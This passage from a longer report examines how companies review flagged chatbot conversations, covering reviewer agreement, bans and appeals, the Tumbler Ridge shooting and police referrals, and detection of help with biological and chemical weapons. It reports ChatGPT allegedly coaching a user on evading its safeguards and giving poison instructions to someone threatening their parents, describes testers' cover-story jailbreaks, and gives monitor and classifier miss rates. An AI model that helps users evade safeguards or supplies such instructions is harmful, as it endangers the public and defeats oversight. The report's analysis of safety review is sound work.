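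The same paper notes that frequent false alarms can instead lead people to stop relying on a system at all. In the example, more than 99% of the flags in the queue are false. A reviewer who has dismissed a hundred false flags in a row could easily dismiss the next flag too quickly, particularly with a backlog like the one reported at OpenAI. So hasty dismissal may be a bigger problem than automation bias when precision is very low, and a smaller one when the software is usually right.

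### Whether reviewers agree with each other

In *Guarding with Judgment* (2026), two annotators labelled 27,819 requests and candidate answers for an AI system as allow, warn, review or refuse. They chose the same label 85.5% of the time, so at least one of them was wrong in about one case in seven.

Simple percentages of this kind can make reviewers look better than they are when most cases are harmless. Two reviewers who each dismissed 99% of the same cases at random would agree about 98% of the time. Researchers therefore often use Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement. A kappa of 0 means the reviewers agree no more often than expected by chance, and 1 means they agree on every case.

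In *Beyond the Flag* (2026), three psychiatrists used the same written scale to rate suicide risk in 20 posts. Their kappas were between 0.94 and 0.96, and no two of them differed by more than one of the four levels on any post. The sample is tiny, but the result suggests that specialists with precise written criteria can agree closely. Agreement is harder to reach when categories are less clearly defined. In *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues, 2026), trained native speakers labelled 540,000 tweets, three people to a tweet, and agreed only moderately about which were hateful. They agreed most about the most extreme hate speech.

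Reviewers probably agree more easily on open threats than on ambiguous remarks. Written criteria only help if specialists can agree on what to include, and for some questions about biology they have not. Reviewers can also agree and still be wrong, for example if three of them all mistake a real plan for fiction.

### People and models on the same cases

In the clearest recent comparison, human reviewers were more accurate than language models. *AI vs. Human Moderators* (Levi, Levi and colleagues, 2025) compared professional reviewers with six models at classifying 1,500 online videos by whether they contained material advertisers might want to avoid, namely drugs, violence or children's content. The reviewers scored 0.98 on F1, a measure that combines precision and recall, and the best models scored 0.91. Gemini 2.0 Flash caught 98% of the risky videos, about the same as the reviewers' 97%.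 But its precision, the share of flagged videos that were actually risky, was 84%, compared with 98% for the reviewers. These figures imply that the model wrongly flagged more than a fifth of the safe videos, and the reviewers only 2% or 3%.

The models made some of their mistakes because they misread context. All of them classed a Japanese video about caffeine addiction as drug content, and two did the same with a video titled "grass dealer" about a lawn-care company. Human reviewers also made mistakes, and one failed to recognise a fictional serial killer whom every model identified. Human review cost $974, compared with $28 for the cheapest of the top-scoring models.

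The human score is probably too high, because a senior colleague decided what counted as correct when checking a sample of the reviewers' work, and colleagues in one company are likely to share assumptions. The authors work for Zefr, a company that sells this kind of classification. About half of the videos were risky, a far higher share than in any queue of chatbot flags. The models are now old, so the gap has probably narrowed.

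A newer comparison, *Are Open-Weight LLMs Ready for Social Media Moderation?* (2026), found no clear gap between human moderators and language models on the easier question of whether Bluesky posts were rude. Pairs of human moderators agreed between 83% and 92% of the time, and the models matched the decisions of Bluesky's own moderation service between 84% and 91% of the time. At these rates, replacing a moderator with a model would change about as many decisions as replacing them with another moderator.

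Tonneau and colleagues tested models on a realistic sample of tweets, of which 0.29% were hateful, and found that no threshold gave both high precision and high recall. Even GPT-5.1, which is much newer than the models Levi and colleagues tested, caught most hate speech only by also flagging many tweets that weren't hateful. The models confused insults with hate and could not reliably tell people who quoted hateful language from people who used it. They were better at ranking tweets. About half of the hateful tweets were among the 3.2% with the highest scores, so moderators could review the highest-scoring tweets first. In a simulation of this approach with Twitter's reported staffing, moderators prevented 24.5% of users' exposure to hate. With more moderators, they could have prevented 80% in English, at a cost of about 1.3% of the company's annual revenue.

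Ranking that good would help little in the example, because 3.2% of a billion conversations is 32 million. Human triage is practical for hate speech partly because hate speech is common.

All three comparisons treat human judgments as the right answer, so a model that was right where the people were wrong would be marked wrong. With that caveat, adding human review to a model's verdict seems mainly to reduce false alarms, especially where quotation, fiction or slang changes the meaning. The evidence that people catch dangers the models miss is much weaker. None of these comparisons used threats made to a chatbot, so the 80% and 5% assumed for reviewers in the example remain guesses.

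### Bans, appeals and reversals

Companies know how often they reverse their own decisions. Anthropic has published the figures for four half-years, starting with Anthropic's *Platform Security* (2025).

| Period | Accounts banned | Appeals | Bans overturned | Share of appeals upheld |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 4.2% |
| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 2.9% |
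| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.3% |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 10.6% |

Between the last two periods, bans rose about eightfold and reversals about 25-fold. The larger rise in reversals could mean that faster, more automated banning caught more innocent people, or that Anthropic became more willing to admit mistakes.

The latest reversals amount to only 0.4% of all bans, but about 96% of banned users did not appeal. If they were wrongly banned as often as those who did, the number of mistaken bans would be about 1.2 million instead of 42,000. The true number could be anywhere between the two, or higher if Anthropic rejected appeals that it should have upheld. People who know they broke the rules have little reason to appeal, which suggests a number nearer the lower end. But an innocent user may open another account or switch to a competitor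 instead of appealing. Some may not know why they were banned, since OpenAI's *Transparency and content moderation* promises only that the company "may notify" users of its reasons.

Reversal rates also depend on who hears the appeal. According to the European Commission, online platforms have reversed 30% of the 165 million moderation decisions that EU users challenged through the platforms' own procedures. Appeals Centre Europe, an independent body for social media disputes, ruled against the platform in more than three-quarters of the over 1,500 decisions covered by its *Transparency Report* (2025). Users chose which cases to bring, and some platforms lost because they had sent no content to examine, so this isn't an error rate either. According to Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* (2026), platforms fail to supply the content in the vast majority of disputes over suspended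 accounts. An outsider who wanted to check a chatbot company's bans would need the conversations themselves.

OpenAI's figures are less useful for this purpose. Its *Trust & transparency* page lists 126,597 reports to the US clearing house for child abuse material in the first half of 2026, but gives no totals for bans, appeals or reversals. The company reports complaints from EU users separately. Its *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter* says that OpenAI counts warnings under "suspension" and may count several actions against one piece of content, so dividing complaints by suspensions would not give an error rate.

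Even complete figures on appeals would cover only one kind of mistake, in which a harmless user loses an account and complains. A dangerous user whose case a reviewer dismissed has good reason to keep quiet, so the company may learn of that mistake only if the user goes on to hurt someone and the police or a journalist finds the conversation.

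## Recognising a user who may commit violence

In June 2025, OpenAI staff read conversations in which Jesse Van Rootselaar, a teenager from Tumbler Ridge in British Columbia, described gun violence to ChatGPT. OpenAI banned her account and did not tell the police. On 10 February 2026 she killed eight people, and OpenAI had to look back at its decision. Outsiders know more about this review than about most others, but mainly from one newspaper investigation, OpenAI's own statements and lawsuits whose claims no court has tested.

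### From the flag to the attack

OpenAI's automated systems flagged the account in June 2025 for "furtherance of violent activities", according to Associated Press' *Canada school shooter's ChatGPT account flagged months ago* (2026). Human reviewers then had to decide whether the user had broken OpenAI's rules and whether to refer her to the police, as O'Leary explained to the Canadian government. OpenAI closed the account for breaking its rules. Some of the dozen or so employees who debated the case urged senior managers to call the police, but the managers decided against it. A spokeswoman later said that a referral would have required a "credible and imminent risk of serious physical harm to others", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI staff debated alerting Canadian police about violent ChatGPT logs*.

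Van Rootselaar got around the ban by opening a second ChatGPT account. In February she killed two members of her family at home and six people at the local secondary school, then killed herself, as Weichel reported in *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits* (2026). She also wounded at least 25 people. OpenAI contacted the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP) after the attack, a police spokesman confirmed in *RCMP confirm police were contacted about Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT* (2026). It discovered the second account after her name became public and shared that with the police too.

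By November 2026 OpenAI faced 41 lawsuits over the Tumbler Ridge shooting, from victims' families, survivors, the school district and the government of British Columbia. According to McIntyre's *OpenAI asks judge to throw out Tumbler Ridge shooting lawsuits* (2026), the plaintiffs claim that two employees who reviewed the account thought its user posed a credible threat and recommended contacting the Canadian authorities. OPB's *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (2026) reports a further allegation that OpenAI's Intelligence and Investigations team wanted to alert the RCMP and that the global affairs team, which handles public relations and policy, overruled it.

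### Detection, judgement and follow-up

The software flagged the account in June 2025, months before the attack, and people read what it had flagged, so a more sensitive classifier would have made no difference at that point.

Detection may have failed later, on the second account. OpenAI has a system that looks for banned users who come back, and it did not find her. O'Leary didn't say whether the second account contained violent messages. OpenAI's classifiers may also have missed those if they existed, but without them OpenAI could only have known to watch the user by linking her to the first account. O'Leary promised better detection of returning users and periodic checks of the thresholds at which the software flags possible violence.

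The judgement is harder to assess, because staff had to decide both what the conversations meant and what to do about them. According to the plaintiffs, the investigators concluded that the conversations "posed a credible threat of gun violence against real people". OpenAI says it saw no credible and imminent planning. These statements could both be true, since a reviewer might have believed that this user could well shoot somebody and still have found no sign that she would do it soon. The managers were not obviously wrong about the timing, since nearly eight months passed before the attack. If the reviewers did think she was dangerous but saw no sign of an imminent attack, they read the conversations well, and the fault was in the rule, which did not cover such a person.

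The plaintiffs offer a less charitable explanation, alleging that Sam Altman and Chris Lehane, who leads the global affairs team, approve decisions about referrals. If they can prove it, the remedy would be to decide who may overrule reviewers and on what grounds. Training reviewers or giving them more time would do little to fix the problem.

Nobody outside OpenAI can yet compare these accounts with what the reviewers read. According to Weichel (2026), in *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history*, the company refused to give the chat records to British Columbia. Its lawyers later tried to keep thousands of the shooter's messages sealed, but Global News' *OpenAI loses bid to keep Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT logs secret* reports that the attempt failed. ChatGPT's replies matter as much as her messages. Global News cites a report in the magazine *Mother Jones* that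 ChatGPT advised her on how to get round its safeguards to obtain information about violent scenarios. If that exchange was in the account that staff reviewed, they had evidence that she was persistent as well as interested in violence.

OpenAI's explanation of its actions is weakest on follow-up after the ban. If a company bans a user without a referral, it can't see what they do next unless it recognises their new account, and the ban gives nobody else a reason to look. OpenAI also seems to have had a second chance to refer the case. O'Leary wrote on 26 February that the company had begun refining its criteria with outside experts "several months ago". If the criteria that would now lead it to refer the account were in force before 10 February, applying them to people already banned for violent content could have brought the case up again in time. O'Leary's letter does not mention a review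 of old bans.

None of this shows that a referral would have saved anyone. British Columbia argues in its lawsuit that "one telephone call to the RCMP could have prevented the tragedy". OpenAI, arguing that the cases belong in a Canadian court, pointed to the roles of local police, mental health treatment and firearms regulation. The police might have visited, found no grounds to act and left. But they could also have combined the chats with evidence that OpenAI did not have. Van Rootselaar had allegedly simulated a mass shooting in a shopping mall on the gaming platform Roblox, and had joined online discussions of gun videos.

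### From evidence of planning to evidence of risk

O'Leary described the old threshold as "credible and imminent planning". A conversation can meet the newer criteria even if the user does not discuss the target, means and timing of an attack, as long as reviewers see a potential risk of imminent violence.

Three hypothetical users show how the thresholds differ. The first writes that he will shoot his manager on Friday with his brother's rifle. He has given a target, a means and a time, so reviewers would refer him under either threshold if they believed him. The second spends weeks going over past school shootings, asks how the attackers felt the night before, and remarks that none of this will matter much longer. She mentions no specific school or gun. Under the old threshold, a reviewer could find her messages disturbing but see no planning in them, while under the new one the same reviewer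 may refer her. The third asks similar questions for a novel, and a reviewer should dismiss his case under both thresholds. The looser threshold makes OpenAI more likely to report the second user, but also more likely to report the third by mistake.

The change has more effect than its wording suggests. OpenAI still requires the danger to be both credible and imminent, and its spokeswoman described the old threshold as a credible and imminent "risk", which is almost exactly how the company describes the new one. The difference is in how much reviewers may infer from a conversation with gaps in it. An outsider can't see that by comparing the two rules, and would need examples of cases that fell on either side of the threshold.

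Giving reviewers more freedom to infer also makes it harder for them to be consistent. The psychiatrists who agreed closely about suicide risk were using a precise written scale. Reviewers have something similar when they can tick off a target, a weapon and a date, but they have much less to guide them when a user mentions none of these and they must judge whether that is reassuring. The outside experts who help with difficult cases may reduce the problem, though experts also disagree.

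Keeping the word "imminent" could still exclude people like Van Rootselaar. *A Study of the Pre-Attack Behaviors of Active Shooters in the United States* (Silver, Simons and Craun, 2018), an FBI report on 63 attackers, found that 77% of those whose planning time could be established had planned for at least a week. A person may therefore be dangerous for weeks or months before an attack is close, and the police have the best chance of intervening during that time. OpenAI's claim that it would now refer the June 2025 account implies that its reviewers interpret "imminent" quite broadly.

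OpenAI has added some responses that are milder than a ban or a call to the police. ChatGPT will be able to end a chat automatically when someone appears to be fixating on violence, and OpenAI may temporarily pause an account after several such chats, according to Reuters' *OpenAI To Limit Weapons Information For Teens on ChatGPT in Violence-Prevention Push* (2026). Unlike a ban, a pause gives the user a reason to wait for the old account instead of opening a new one. But ending a chat leaves reviewers with less to read, and a user who was about to say something revealing may say it to another company's chatbot.

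### Referrals that led to action

OpenAI has pointed to two cases as evidence that its referrals work. In one, police in the Brazilian state of Espírito Santo arrested a 36-year-old farmer who had allegedly spent two months telling ChatGPT how he would kill his eight-year-old son and attack the police. OpenAI had passed information about him to the FBI, which forwarded it to Brazil's Ministry of Justice. He spent 54 days in custody. On 13 August 2026 the authorities released him with an electronic bracelet and an order to stay away from his son, according to a news report that Rijo summarises.

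If the accusation is true, the referral did what a good referral should, because the information passed through two governments and reached people who could separate the man from the child. But his lawyer denies that he is guilty, and objects that OpenAI gave investigators only what the man had typed, without ChatGPT's replies. This objection is serious whether or not he is guilty. A violent message may answer a question from the chatbot or continue a story the user has been writing with it, and a police officer who reads only the user's side has less context than the reviewer who made the referral.

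The accused man had also allegedly named a victim, a member of his household, and returned to the subject for two months. Reviewers might well have referred him under the old threshold, so the case is weak evidence for the looser threshold, which is meant to catch people who leave out such details.

OpenAI's other example is a cyberstalking case in South Palm Beach, Florida, which the television station WPBF reported. Cyberstalking can come before violence and is harmful in itself, but it usually leaves more to check than a fantasy does, because there is a victim who can say what happened and often a record of messages. Police can therefore confirm or reject such a referral fairly quickly, unlike one based on a general interest in massacres.

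Brinsa counted two referrals by Anthropic within six weeks in 2026, so the company is also willing to report Claude users to the police. Two cases are far too few to estimate how often its reviewers are right.

All of these cases became public because police or prosecutors acted. A referral that police ignored, or that ended with a short conversation on a doorstep and an apology, would probably never make the news. So published cases will make referrals look more accurate than they are, even if every company reports them honestly.

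### Over 200 referrals in three months

OpenAI's *Community safety report and new protections for teens*, published on 30 October 2026, gave the first quarterly figure for referrals. The company made more than 200 between July and September, or over two a day, and wrote that they were "making a positive difference in disrupting violent plots".

Rijo notes that OpenAI did not say which countries or agencies received the referrals, how many concerned threats to particular people, or how many led to arrests or charges. It also gave no total for any earlier quarter, so the figure can't show whether the looser criteria led to more referrals. A company could make 200 referrals by reporting nearly every serious case its staff see, or by reporting a small fraction of them.

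The Brazilian case does not fill the gap, and it probably isn't one of the 200. The man left custody on 13 August after 54 days, so he must have entered it around 20 June, before the quarter began. The referral that led to his arrest would then belong to the previous quarter, for which OpenAI gave no total.

The most useful missing number is how many cases reviewers considered for referral and rejected. In the worked example, which uses assumed numbers, reviewers forwarded 565 conversations a day for further review, most of them harmless. OpenAI makes about two referrals a day, which suggests either that dangerous users are much rarer than in the example or that the later stages of review remove nearly everyone, including some people who are dangerous. The referral count fits both explanations, which have very different implications for the public.

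### Why violent talk is a weak signal

Threat assessment is the work of judging whether a particular person is moving towards an attack and, if so, how to stop them. Schools, police forces and the US Secret Service practise it. Practitioners distinguish making a threat from posing one. In *Assassination in the United States* (1999), Fein and Vossekuil studied 83 people who had attacked public figures in the United States, or come close to it, since 1949. Fewer than a tenth had sent a direct threat to the target or to the police.

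Attackers often tell someone about their intentions beforehand, which researchers call leakage. Vossekuil and colleagues (2002) examined 37 attacks on American schools for *The Final Report and Findings of the Safe School Initiative*. Only 17% of the attackers had threatened their targets directly, but in 81% of the attacks at least one other person knew beforehand that the attacker was considering or planning it. Silver and colleagues found leakage in 56% of the adult and teenage attackers they studied for the FBI. People may now tell a chatbot some of what they used to tell a friend, and this is the best reason to think that reviewers could find any attackers.

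However, these researchers studied people who had already attacked, so their figures show how many attackers talk about violence beforehand. A reviewer needs to know what share of the people who talk about violence will attack. That share is tiny, because violent thoughts are common. Most of the American students whom Kenrick and Sheets surveyed for *Homicidal Fantasies* (1993) had at some time imagined killing someone.

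Assessors therefore give more weight to what a person does, such as getting a weapon, visiting the planned location or rehearsing the attack. They also try to find out what has changed in the person's life and whether anything is holding them back. A user may reveal some of this to a chatbot, especially over many weeks, but a reviewer cannot call the user's family or ask whether there is a gun in the house.

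People who can ask such questions seem to judge threats reasonably well. Cornell, Maeng and colleagues (2018), in *Student Threat Assessment as a Standard School Safety Practice*, analysed 1,865 cases from schools in Virginia, where the law requires teams of staff to assess students' threats. The odds that a student would try to carry out a threat were about 12 times higher when the team had classed it as serious, with an uncertainty range of 5 to 30. The true difference could be larger, because schools presumably prevented some attempts by acting on the threats they took seriously. It could also be smaller, because the teams reported the outcomes themselves and may have been more likely to class a threat as serious if they knew of an attempt.

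These results don't carry over directly to a company's reviewers, because most threats in schools are about fights, not mass murder, and the school teams know the students. But the results do support treating a referral as a request for someone to find out more. The reviewer would not have to be sure that the user will attack, only that the conversation is worrying enough for someone with access to the user's life to check. That supports a fairly low threshold for referral where the police or a local threat assessment team can check discreetly. A low threshold is much harder to justify where the likely response is to send armed officers to the user's door, and Geist's warning about investigations of innocent people applies fully there.

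### What outcome data could settle

A blind test would avoid the hindsight that weakens OpenAI's claim about the Tumbler Ridge account. OpenAI could take several hundred accounts that it banned for violent content, include a few whose owners later attacked someone, and cut off every record at the date of the ban. Reviewers who did not know the outcomes would then apply the new, looser criteria. These would look like a clear improvement if the reviewers referred the future attackers and ten other people, but if they referred 300 others, the test would mainly show that the criteria cover almost everyone in the sample. The Tumbler Ridge case is now too famous for the test, so OpenAI would have to use less well-known cases.

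What officers find at the time is a better measure of a real referral's success than whether violence follows. Later violence is misleading because if the police take away a man's gun and he never hurts anyone, the referral looks like a false alarm. Officers could tell the company whether the person had a weapon or a written plan, whether the police already knew of the danger, and whether they thought the visit was worth making. This measure would still be imperfect, since a real attacker may have hidden everything and a harmless collector may own several guns. But a few hundred such answers would be far more informative than the number of referrals. OpenAI promised to set up direct points of contact with the Canadian police, and officers could use these to send their answers.

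The users whom reviewers decided not to refer are harder to study, but they matter most for assessing the criticism that OpenAI is too cautious. Studying them would require comparing their names with later police or court records. An independent body could do this and give the company only totals. That would reduce the intrusion on these users, most of whom have done nothing wrong, but would not remove it.

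The study would also have to be large. If researchers followed 1,000 such users for a year and none of them attacked anyone, the true rate could still be as high as about 3 in 1,000, by a standard rule of thumb that divides three by the number of people followed. If reviewers closed 100,000 cases of this kind in a year, those cases could include as many as 300 attackers without contradicting the study. Following tens of thousands of users would narrow the range, but only the largest companies have that many.

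An easier comparison would use borderline cases. OpenAI assesses risk with structured criteria, so it could compare people who fell just short of a referral with people who only just qualified. The two groups should be similar except in how the company treated them. If the people just below the threshold later committed violence more often, that would suggest both that referrals prevent harm and that the threshold is too high. Attacks are so rare that researchers would probably have to count less serious outcomes too, such as arrests for assault or breaches of restraining orders.

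OpenAI's first Community Safety Report, due in early 2027, will cover July to December 2026. The company has promised anonymised examples of violence-related harm and "relevant data" on how well its safeguards work, with updates every six months. It has not committed to publishing referrals by country or the number of bans. Rijo notes that OpenAI will decide which findings are meaningful enough to share.

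## Recognising help with biological and chemical weapons

When a user describes a shooting to a chatbot, the reviewer mainly has to work out what the user might do, but when a user asks how to make a poison, the reviewer also has to assess the chatbot's reply, because a good answer may have made the user more dangerous. The reviewer has to judge the topic, the real help the reply gives (the "uplift") and the user's intent separately. A reviewer without scientific training can usually tell from a written list whether the topic is dangerous. Judging uplift takes a biologist or a chemist, and often a specialist within those fields. Even a specialist cannot establish from a transcript whether the user means harm.

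### Topic and intent

Suppose a home brewer asks ChatGPT why her yeast keeps dying before the beer has fermented. The answer will cover temperature, cleanliness and food, which also matter to a vaccine researcher growing other microbes and to someone trying to grow a dangerous one. This knowledge is dual-use, meaning it has both legitimate and harmful uses. Nobody would flag the brewer's question, but if she wrote "my culture" instead of mentioning yeast and beer, a classifier might flag it, and the reviewer would have little information for judging her purpose.

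A list of dangerous topics broad enough to include her question would include most of microbiology. A list can also be too narrow. Pearl (2026), in *Report Says ‘Hundreds’ of Users Asked ChatGPT About Bioweapons and Poisons*, mentions a news report that members of Boko Haram, a jihadist group in Nigeria, asked a chatbot how to modify motorcycles for jumping and then used them in an attack. No sensible list would include motorcycle maintenance. Pearl thinks the group's intent was murderous but the chatbot gave them little uplift, because a reputable book on the subject would probably have helped them too.

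A user's intent is hard to judge because honest and dishonest users give the same explanations. Kevin Esvelt, a biologist who has consulted for Anthropic and OpenAI, tests chatbots by posing as a crime writer looking for a plausible plot, an ethicist who wants to educate people or, often, a version of himself, according to an article on the MIT Media Lab's website. A real attacker could use any of these stories. The Star's *AI bots told scientists how to make biological weapons* (2026) describes an evening in the summer of 2025 when a chatbot explained to David Relman, a microbiologist at Stanford University, how to plan a massacre. An AI company had hired him to test the product before its release, but a stranger reading the transcript might not have guessed that.

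A plain statement of intent to cause harm does not prove that the user means it, since someone testing a chatbot's safeguards has good reason to type one. A reviewer can learn more from the user's other conversations, which might show, for example, months of coursework in the same subject. The most useful evidence is usually outside the chatbot, such as whether the user works in a laboratory, what they have bought, and whether they have quarrelled with anyone.

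### Why uplift takes a specialist

To judge uplift, a reviewer has to know whether the answer is correct and whether it gives the user something they lacked and could not easily have found elsewhere. An answer's length and confident tone are poor guides to either. GNET, a research network on extremism and technology, describes a chatbot's reply of several thousand words that resembled a step-by-step protocol for producing a dangerous virus, but in which experts found technical inaccuracies. A lay reviewer would probably have ranked that reply among the most alarming in the queue. The same reviewer might have passed over a two-sentence reply that correctly told a more skilled user why an experiment had failed.

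Developers also need specialists to tell them what to look for. "Anything where there isn’t an expert warning them, they can’t fix," Esvelt said of the companies. He thinks they should block a wider range of biology.

But even a biologist may not be able to tell whether a chatbot's answer is right if the model outperforms most specialists on that kind of question. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the company's report on the model's risks and tests, includes 322 questions about virology experiments that had gone wrong, supplied by SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks. When SecureBio gave the test to 36 virology experts, they scored 22.1% on average, while Astra scored 55.8%. An answer counted only if it picked out every true statement and no false one, so the experts knew more than their score suggests.

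Experts still have an advantage on some tasks. On a test about correcting errors in published laboratory protocols, Astra scored 41.4%, below the 54% threshold that OpenAI derived from the stronger performers among 19 scientists with doctorates. A company that wants reliable judgements of uplift therefore probably needs several kinds of specialist and a way to send each answer to the right one.

A correct answer gives uplift only if it helps the person do more than they could have done without it. Researchers measure this by comparing people who have a model with people who have only the internet. In an early OpenAI study with 50 experts and 50 students, access to GPT-4 raised average accuracy on a ten-point scale by only 0.88 points for the experts and 0.25 for the students, according to AI CERTs, a certification company. Later models helped more in written tests. In a trial described in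 Anthropic's 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4, people with the model scored 63% on written plans for acquiring a biological weapon, compared with 25% for people with only the internet.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) reports a randomised trial in which 153 novices attempted harmless laboratory tasks. Of those with access to language models, 5.2% completed the core tasks, compared with 6.6% of those with only the internet. The groups were too small to rule out a benefit, and the models are now more than a year old. But the trial gives a reason to doubt that a much better plan makes a novice much more capable. A reviewer cannot tell from an impressive plan whether the user could carry it out in the laboratory.

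The same answer can also help one user and not another. In *챗GPT, 생물학 무기·독극물 제조법 술술*, the Korean journalist 이 (2026) reports a warning from Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, which studies catastrophic risks from AI. Chaudhry fears that a terrorist group with skilled staff and resources could use AI to analyse a failed experiment and improve the next attempt. An answer that is useless to a curious teenager might save such a group months of work. So even a reviewer who can check an answer perfectly has to guess how much the user already knew.

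### The July 2026 investigation

On 25 July 2026 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that hundreds of users around the world had asked ChatGPT about poisons and biological weapons since OpenAI upgraded it in the summer of 2025. OpenAI told the newspaper that most of the questions were about poisons. Employees said some of the answers were so patient and detailed that a high school biology student could have followed them. Experts on biology and terrorism later reviewed the exchanges and judged some of the answers "deadly accurate", according to the *Journal* as quoted by Pearl. OpenAI suspended the accounts but did not notify any authority, and US law did not require it to.

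CybersecAsia's *Investigative report reveals upgraded AI chatbot provided biological weapons instructions* (2026) says that hundreds of users asked for such instructions and that the chatbot provided detailed, workable answers. It also notes that not all of them got the same level of detail, and that nobody has published the number of accurate answers. Some summaries still give the impression that every user received a working recipe.

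OpenAI had warned in June 2025 that successors to its o3 model could help people with little scientific training to develop biological weapons, as Fortune (2025) reported. According to the technology site BGR, the company said that ChatGPT would not respond to a risky request and that a person would review the conversation. For dual-use requests, the chatbot would leave out any steps that a user could act on. Where the outside experts judged an answer accurate, the safeguards that should have stopped it evidently failed.

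Detection worked better, at least for the users in the report, since OpenAI found and suspended them. Pearl points out that the *Journal* does not fully explain how. The total includes only users who were noticed, so it doesn't measure recall. A few hundred people out of more than a billion is reassuring if the company's systems caught nearly everyone, but if they caught one in ten, thousands more kept their accounts.

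None of the published summaries gives the time from an answer to the user's suspension or to the experts' review. Even a same-day suspension may come too late to prevent a single poisoning, but it might still disrupt work on a biological weapon. OpenAI believes that one of the main obstacles for novices is hands-on laboratory skill, including troubleshooting. Someone who runs into difficulties after a first answer needs to ask more questions, which a suspended user can't do from the same account.

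In the hardest case to defend, a user asked in early 2026 how to make a highly toxic substance and wrote that it was for killing their parents. ChatGPT gave detailed instructions, according to *“부모 살해할 거야” 독극물 제조법 묻자 술술* (김, 2026). The user may have been testing the chatbot, and nobody has established whether any of the people in the report had real plans. But a police officer could have checked with a visit or a few phone calls, which is much more than a reviewer could do with the transcript.

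OpenAI replied that it passes such queries to the police when it judges that they pose a credible real-world danger. It also said that it designs its models to refuse harmful requests, evaluates them before release and can "identify and disrupt" attempts to obtain harmful biological information. It says it has since strengthened the relevant safeguards. OpenAI describes a sensible policy but does not explain why a threat against two identifiable people fell outside it. OpenAI may have had evidence that the threat was a test. If it did not, the failure resembles the one in the Tumbler Ridge case.

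The *Journal* also described a dispute about how cautious the model should be. The Decoder's *Hundreds asked ChatGPT for poison and bioweapon recipes* reports that OpenAI had internally flagged GPT-5 as high-risk in the summer of 2025 but lowered the rating that autumn, even though employees kept finding problematic answers after the model's release. Executives reportedly told staff that the models should not refuse too often, so as not to block health researchers. The brewer's question shows that this concern is fair, but every refusal the company removes for researchers' sake leaves more work for the people who review answers after users have received them.

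### How developers review this traffic

OpenAI's public documents have been more cautious than the reported downgrade suggests. Its safety rules set a level called High for models that could give novices meaningful help in creating known severe threats. OpenAI applied that level in July 2025 to ChatGPT agent, a version that can carry out tasks on a computer. A few weeks later it applied the level to GPT-5 as what it called a precaution, acknowledging that it had no definitive evidence that the model could help a novice in this way. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) and the card for GPT-6 Astra treat those models as High too. If a company with months of testing and outside experts can't be certain how much a model helps novices, a reviewer with a few minutes to read one conversation will often be unsure too.

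Models at that level get extra monitoring. *Risky Business*, from the American non-profit Nuclear Threat Initiative, describes OpenAI's layers of safeguards. OpenAI first trains the model to refuse dangerous requests and to avoid giving step-by-step instructions for risky biological work. Software then flags conversations about biology and analyses whether the answers are dangerous, and human experts also watch for violations. The company looks for new weaknesses too, partly by monitoring social media, so that it can fix them quickly.

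It makes sense to check whether a conversation is about biology before checking whether it is dangerous. A small, fast model can discard the recipes and tax questions, and a slower one can then examine the conversations about biology. Experts come last because there are few of them. Their time is probably best spent on answers that are hard for the software to classify, and on correcting the definitions it uses, since a definition improved by a virologist applies to every later conversation.

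For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI has added a milder response than suspension. If it flags a user as potentially high-risk, it can make the model refuse a broader range of dual-use requests from that person. This makes a false positive less harmful. A wrongly flagged graduate student would get less helpful answers instead of losing her account, though she might never learn why. It also lets OpenAI act on a suspicion before a reviewer has resolved it.

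Requests spread over many sessions or several providers are harder to see, because no single reviewer has the whole series.

Anthropic has used similar defences, including classifiers that can block an answer, since it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 with stricter safeguards against chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. To accommodate legitimate scientists, Anthropic can exempt vetted customers from some of the blocking, and OpenAI announced a programme in 2025 to give approved life-science institutions fuller answers to dual-use questions.

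With trusted access, somebody checks an institution, its work and its safety controls once, so reviewers don't have to guess from each conversation whether a user who claims to be a virologist is one. This works less well for students, independent researchers and scientists at institutions the company has never heard of. A respectable employer also doesn't guarantee good intentions. The FBI concluded that a scientist at a US army biodefence laboratory sent the 2001 anthrax letters, which killed five people.

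The error rates that the companies have published are for the software. OpenAI reported that a monitor for its o3 model would have blocked all but 4 of the 309 unsafe conversations (98.7%) that testers produced in about a thousand hours. OpenAI noted that the test did not cover people who change their approach after being blocked, and that it relied on human monitoring for those. Reviewers are useful here because a scientist who is refused may rephrase once or twice and give up, whereas forty attempts in an evening deserve a closer look.

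The high success rate is consistent with the *Journal*'s findings. If 300 people made such requests and the monitor performed as it had in the test, about 4 would have got an answer. Without knowing the number of accurate answers, nobody outside OpenAI can tell whether the real system did much worse than it did in the test.

Anthropic has measured how often its classifiers miss dangerous requests and how often they block ordinary ones. In *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), Sharma, Tong and colleagues tested 10,000 artificial attempts to get dangerous information from Claude. The classifiers cut the success rate from 86% to 4.4% and refused an additional 0.38% of ordinary conversations. A newer version, described in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), blocks about 0.05% of real traffic. On a service with 100 million conversations a day, that would still be 50,000 blocked conversations,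 nearly all of them presumably harmless. Reviewers can look at only a sample of these, so scientists using the service depend mostly on the software's judgement or on trusted access.

Outside tests have so far concentrated on how capable the models are. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* describes tests of the model with OpenAI's biological content filters switched off. The results show how much a user might learn if the filters failed, but not how often they fail. To measure how well its human reviewers judge answers, a company could give them a mixture of dangerous, harmless and merely impressive-looking ones that a panel of specialists had already graded. The ChatGPT exchanges that the biology and terrorism experts reviewed would suit this test, and reviewers could grade them without knowing the experts' verdicts.

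### Controlling the materials instead

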